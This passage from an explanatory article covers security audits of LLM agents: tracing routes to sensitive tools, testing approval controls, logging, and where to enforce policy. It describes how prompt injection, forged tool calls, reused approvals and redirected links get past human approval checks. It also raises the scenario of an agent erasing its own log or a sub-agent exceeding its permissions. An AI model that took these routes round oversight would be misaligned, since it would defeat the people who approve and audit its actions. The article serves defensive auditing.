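A developer can check every component in an SBOM and still miss a fault in how the components fit together. Suppose three teams each test one part of the summarising agent. The model's maker tests its resistance to prompt injection, the framework's maintainers test that the approval step waits for a person, and the developer confirms that the confidential-file tool is on the approval list. All three tests pass. But the application lets users submit a message history, and the framework runs a tool call at the end of that history without a model turn, as Strands does. The approval step runs only after a model turn, so if the history ends with a call to the confidential-file tool, the tool opens the file without a manager seeing the request.

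*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) describes a gap of this kind in the coding agent Aider. In one of Aider's modes, one model plans a change and a second model edits the code. The function that connects them turns off a check on the plan. Instructions planted in a project's README file could pass through this handoff and affect the code the second model wrote. Testing either model alone would not reveal the disabled check.

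Hossain and colleagues attribute much of agents' insecurity to weak isolation between layers, which lets a flaw in one layer spread to others. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries similarly call component-level analysis "insufficient" for these systems. Testing components separately is still worthwhile because it takes fewer resources and makes faults easier to locate. An audit of the whole agent also checks whether anything can reach a tool without passing the control meant to protect it.

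### A procedure, applied to the summarising agent

Suppose the developer of the summarising agent requires a manager to approve each use of the confidential-file tool and lets the summarising tool open files only in the project folder. The framework saves its state in a database while it waits for the manager's approval.

The auditor works backwards through the code from each tool to find everything that can start it. Two tools may reach the same data, so a list of tools is not enough. For example, the summarising tool also opens files, so a link in the project folder could lead it to the confidential file. The list below therefore covers routes to the file as well as to the tool.

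| Route to the confidential file | Control that should apply | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the confidential-file tool | Manager's approval | Have a scripted model make the call |
| A user submits a history that ends in a tool call | Rejection of tool calls written by users | Submit a harmless call this way |
| A paused run resumes | The manager's answer, for that exact call | Reject the call, then resume |
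| The framework restores an older checkpoint | One use per approval | Approve once, then restore and resume again |
| The summarising tool follows a link | A path check at the moment of reading | Redirect the link after an earlier check |
| Another program uses the agent's credentials | The file server's own permissions | Request the file from outside the agent |

The next step is to confirm that each route passes through its control. A scripted model, which always makes the same tool call, is better for this than a real one. If a real model declines to open a file, the test doesn't show whether the approval step works. Three of the four agents in Lazer and colleagues' shell-command test had this problem. Tests with a real model are still useful for estimating how often the controls will be needed.

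Some controls exist only as written instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software. The summarising agent's system prompt, for example, prohibits disclosing confidential files. Unless code also blocks disclosure, the auditor should record that rule as unenforced.

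The auditor then makes each control fail. For the approval step, this means shutting down the approval service, delaying its answer past the time limit, returning a malformed answer and deleting its configuration. The file should stay closed every time. Running CrewAI's code tool on a server without Docker would similarly have exposed its fallback to restricted Python. The auditor should also add a harmless new tool without listing it for approval. In LangChain that tool would run without review, so the developer might add a start-up check that blocks the agent from launching until someone has classified every tool.

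To check that the tool runs only with the arguments the manager approved, the auditor requests a project's budget, has the manager approve the request, and changes the saved file name to the payroll file before the run resumes. The tool should refuse. Because links can change, the auditor needs to know which file the tool read as well as the file's name. In a second test, the auditor changes the saved arguments so that the rule no longer requires review, then has the manager reject the request. LangChain ignores the rejection in this case.

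An audit describes only the versions it covered, so Mellafe Zuvic tied each finding about missing argument checks to a particular public version of the code. The developer should repeat the tests after every upgrade and after any change to the model, the system prompt, the tool descriptions or the approval list. With two tools, six routes and four conditions for the control (it approves, refuses, returns an error or is missing), there are at most 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 basic tests. A scripted model can run them automatically on each new build.

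Automated tests cover only the routes somebody listed, so the auditor also has to look for new ones. Tests written for the first pair of agents in Google's ADK repository, for example, would not have covered the two the team added days later.

In this example, the audit's most useful finding might be that the agent doesn't need the confidential-file tool to summarise project reports. Removing the tool would eliminate most of the risk and make most of the tests unnecessary. The link in the project folder would still need attention, because the summarising tool could follow it.

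### How many faults whole-agent audits find

Lv and colleagues built AgentLens to automate much of this work. It reads an agent's code and configuration, maps how the components call one another, and marks suspected weaknesses and existing guardrails on the map. It then finds paths from outside input to sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file. For each path, a language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the conversation with the agent's guardrails in place and checks whether a security violation occurred. Security experts reviewed the findings.

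The researchers audited five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. They tested 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have CVEs. Each audit took about 40 minutes on average. The map marked an average of 107 suspected weak points per agent, which path tracing narrowed to 14 paths to test.

To estimate how much such an audit misses, Lv and colleagues also ran AgentLens on a version of OpenClaw with 20 known vulnerabilities. It found 15 of them and raised no false alarms. On its own, the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, found none in one attempt and two in each of two others. Stronger models have appeared since, so AgentLens's advantage over a model working alone may now be smaller.

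| Confirmed vulnerabilities | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Traces paths, then tests them over several turns | Sends single test messages | Reads code without running it |
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The failures of the other two programs help explain the gap. Agent Audit reported dummy keys in Langflow's test files as exposed credentials. AgentFuzz identified 44 potentially dangerous operations in Aider, but none of its 30 test messages reached one.

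These results are good evidence that tracing and testing paths finds real faults, but the size of the advantage is less certain because AgentLens's own developers ran the comparison. The 75% detection rate on OpenClaw covers only known flaws, and the harder ones may still be undiscovered. Whether some of the findings are faults in the agent is also debatable. Two of the 12 CVEs concern agents that wrote insecure database code because they were following a project's coding standard, which a more careful model might have refused to do. The guardrails stayed on throughout, so the study provides no evidence about what happens when one fails.

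*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) splits published vulnerabilities by date, so that an audit tool's detection rules can be written from the older ones and tested on the newer ones. This is closer to an auditor's situation than testing the tool on flaws its developers already know.

No single tool finds every kind of fault. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops in which an agent can repeat costly actions without an effective limit. It lists earlier tools that check a workflow's structure, the use of sandboxes or the exposure of private data, and reports that none of them looks for these loops. An auditor who relies on one tool therefore needs to know which faults it isn't designed to find.

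### What the log must record

Tests before release can't cover every situation, so investigators also need records from real runs. A list of tool calls helps, but it can't show whether each call was authorised.

| Record for each tool call | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| The model turn that produced it | Whether the model made the call or someone inserted it |
| The requesting user and the sources the model had read | Whose request it was, and whether outside text could have influenced it |
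| The policy decision and the version of the rule | Whether a check ran, and with what outcome |
| The approver, the time and the number of uses | Who agreed, and whether one approval covered several actions |
| The arguments approved and the arguments executed | Whether the person approved the action that took place |
| The result | What the tool returned or changed |
| Versions of the model, framework, tools, prompt and settings | Whether a known flaw applied, and which audit covered this configuration |

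The model's own account can't replace these records, because it may be wrong about what the model read or why it acted. The framework's code has to write each entry as the event happens.

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, measured what happens when such details are missing. They simulated 240 agent runs and planted a fault in half of them. In some of the faulty runs, an approval could be reused after the agent returned to an earlier state. In others, a sub-agent exceeded its permissions, or a summary of the conversation dropped one of the user's restrictions.

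| Type of record | Faults detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity records | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full records, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Investigators could trace only 48.3% of the faults to the correct step when the records lacked the fields that link each piece of data to its source. Writing a full record typically took just 12 to 82 microseconds, and the average size was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand entries would need about half a megabyte, plus storage for the full text.

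The near-perfect detection rate is weak evidence about real incidents, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults. The low scores for ordinary logs are more informative. If a log has no approval count, for example, an auditor cannot determine from it whether the agent used one approval twice. Shah and Kathrotia also cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the monitor wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

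### Current tracing standards

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, so that different monitoring products can read the same data. It calls the record of one operation a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. These fields cover part of the table above, but the agent spans have no field for a policy decision or the person who approved a call.

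Recording the text of messages, the system prompt and the tool definitions is optional, which is reasonable because messages often contain personal data and tool definitions can be large. But after an incident, a team that keeps the defaults may know which agent ran and for how long, yet be unable to reconstruct the input the model had received. Developers can add their own fields for approvals and policy decisions, but these have the same compatibility problem as custom fields in an SBOM.

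The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes how successive versions added details of tool calls and support for MCP. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and OpenTelemetry says existing software should keep producing the old format unless a developer opts into the new one. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same action under different names, and a search for one name would miss the other agent's records.

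### Where to keep the log

An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a person reviews it. The framework still has to submit entries, so it can send them to a separate service using a credential that lets it add records but not change or remove them.

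A hash chain makes later tampering easier to detect. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. Someone who controls the whole store could still recalculate every later hash. To detect that, the operator has to keep a copy of a recent hash somewhere the attacker can't reach. Shah and Kathrotia describe one system that can publish such hashes on a public ledger.

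None of this helps if the entry was false when the framework wrote it. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the framework is intact, but the malicious package releases of 2026 ran code in the same process as the framework. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask whether investigators can trust an agent's logs after an attack, since the attacker may have tried to hide the evidence.

Independent records offer some protection. In the worked example, the file server can keep its own log of every file it opens. If that log contains a read of the payroll file with no matching tool call in the agent's log, something bypassed the dispatch layer or removed the entry. Comparing the logs would also reveal an attacker who used stolen credentials without going through the agent, but not a forged request that passed through the dispatch layer normally, so each tool call still needs to be linked to a model turn.

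The auditor should also test what the agent does when the logging service is down. Stopping every task might be excessive for a tool that summarises public reports, but opening a confidential file without leaving a record would be hard to justify.

Detailed logs create a privacy problem, because a log of every file the agent read may become as sensitive as the files. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes (hashes that only someone with a secret key can calculate) for identifiers, and encrypting the full text or restricting access to it. Matching hashes can show that the approved and executed arguments were identical, but an investigator studying what the agent did with a file will still need the full text.

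### Where enforcement belongs

A check on a tool call can run in the framework, in the application's own code or in a separate gateway between the agent and the services it uses. The location determines what information the check can use and how it can be bypassed.

The framework has the message history and the model turn behind each call, so it is well placed to reject a forged one. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* proposes that every framework provide hooks, which are fixed points where it hands an event to policy code and waits for a decision. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on machine identities, lists hooks for tool calls, memory access and the creation of sub-agents. A company could then write a policy once and use it with several frameworks. Microsoft has published a similar Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, in which a portable file defines when to apply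 each policy.

Both projects have commercial roots. OWASP's standard came from the security company Zenity and joined OWASP in September 2026, according to the news site Forkast. But the standard is free to use, and its launch announcement on Business Wire says no company controls it.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the makers of Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and several other coding agents adopted hooks independently. It also cites research in which a monitor at the hooks raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%, with no violations. The 93% figure is hard to interpret because the newsletter doesn't explain how compliance could be below 100% if there were no violations. Hooks also run only when the framework calls them. The AWS and ADK flaws were in framework code, and a hook attached only to the model turn would not have run when a caller supplied the tool call.

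Application code has more context for judging an action. It can compare a refund with the customer's order, or a file request with the list of people on the project. OpenAI's advice to put validation next to the tool follows this reasoning. However, every developer then has to write such checks for every tool. Mistakes in a popular framework affect many users, but many researchers may look for them, while attackers may be the only people looking for mistakes in one company's refund check.

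A gateway runs as a separate program and can hold the credentials for the services behind it. A forged tool call, or a request from a compromised agent process, must still satisfy the gateway's rules. Redpanda's *CoreBreak proves agent guardrails must live outside the agent* (2026) makes this case most forcefully, but Redpanda sells such a gateway.

Redpanda ran 3,621 prompt injection trials with four models. Agents protected only by rules in their prompts leaked data or took a forbidden action in 57.6% of trials, compared with 0.2% for agents behind the gateway. Redpanda also tested having a second model review the agent's answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this arrangement still failed in 58.6% of trials because the review came after the tools had run. Agents behind the gateway had no failures in the same trials and completed more of the assigned work (66.2% against 58.7%).

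The differences are large, but the trials compared the gateway with weak alternatives. None of the reported comparisons put the same fixed rules in the framework or beside the tool. The results therefore support applying fixed rules before an action, but they don't show that a gateway is the best place for them. The trials also tested prompt injection, whereas the CoreBreak flaws named in Redpanda's title involved forged calls and approvals.

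A gateway has drawbacks that Redpanda's figures do not measure. Somebody has to maintain it, and if it stops working, every tool behind it should stop too. It also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Redpanda acknowledges that no policy engine changes a sandbox's network access, so code in a sandbox that can reach cloud credentials may bypass the gateway. A forged call can still do whatever the rules allow a genuine call to do, which may include paying a refund.

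An auditor can't rely on mathematical proof alone either. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system whose core checks each call and uses up the relevant approval before the tool runs. The paper proves properties of that core, but the proofs assume that the code passing calls to it works, that developers have described the tools correctly and that human reviewers judge well. An auditor would still have to test those assumptions.

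For the summarising agent, the strongest single measure is probably to have the file server check the requesting user's permissions. This check would cover all six routes in the table, as long as none of them can substitute the agent's broader credentials for the user's. It would not stop a planted instruction from misusing a file the user is allowed to read, so the manager's approval and the framework's check for a genuine model turn would still be useful. A gateway makes more sense when many agents use the same file server and their developers can't be relied on to apply the same rules.

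### What OWASP and governments ask for

OWASP published a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the list as the work of hundreds of contributors. The table shows one way an auditor might apply each category to the summarising agent.

| OWASP category | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Plant a harmless instruction in a report and see whether the agent follows it |
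| Tool misuse | Script a call to a tool that the task doesn't need |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Request a file that the user may not read |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Compare the installed packages with the lockfile |
| Unexpected code execution | Confirm that no tool runs its arguments as code |
| Memory and context poisoning | See whether a planted claim reaches a later session |
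| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forge a handoff from another agent |
| Cascading failures | Return a wrong result from one tool and trace its effects |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Compare what the manager sees with what will run |
| Rogue agents | Confirm that an operator can stop a run and revoke its access |

The list also introduces "least agency", which Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes beyond least privilege because an agent might, for example, need permission to read a folder without needing the freedom to decide when to read it.

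The categories help an auditor check that no whole type of risk has been ignored. They help less with finding a particular fault, because they describe attacks and outcomes rather than the routes an attack takes through an agent. ADK's forged confirmation could fall under tool misuse or privilege abuse, but an auditor would still have to notice that a confirmation in the session history could start a tool.

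The joint government guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is closer to the procedure above. It recommends an authorisation decision on each request, because a decision made at start-up may no longer be valid when the agent acts. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Amazon's command tool for Strands broke this rule. The guidance also recommends logging tool use in a form people can read and checking the logs against independent monitoring systems.

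For audits of the whole system, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method for finding hazards in the interactions between components, including the people involved. They recommend a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents. Both fit the problem well, though the guidance cites no study of how many faults they find in agents.

The guidance gives deny lists as an example of a hard constraint, but the blocklists in Semantic Kernel and ADK failed because they were incomplete. It recommends keeping an agent partly working when some functions fail. This is sensible when a search tool fails but dangerous when the approval step does. It also suggests having a second agent validate tasks, but that agent may share the first one's weaknesses.

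The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until security practices mature, though many companies already use them for more. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government bodies to make people accountable for an agent's outcomes, keep records that others can audit, and monitor the full system. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate also called for regular red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. None of this guidance sets a minimum number of routes to test or a detection rate that an audit should achieve, so two agents could pass after very different amounts of scrutiny.
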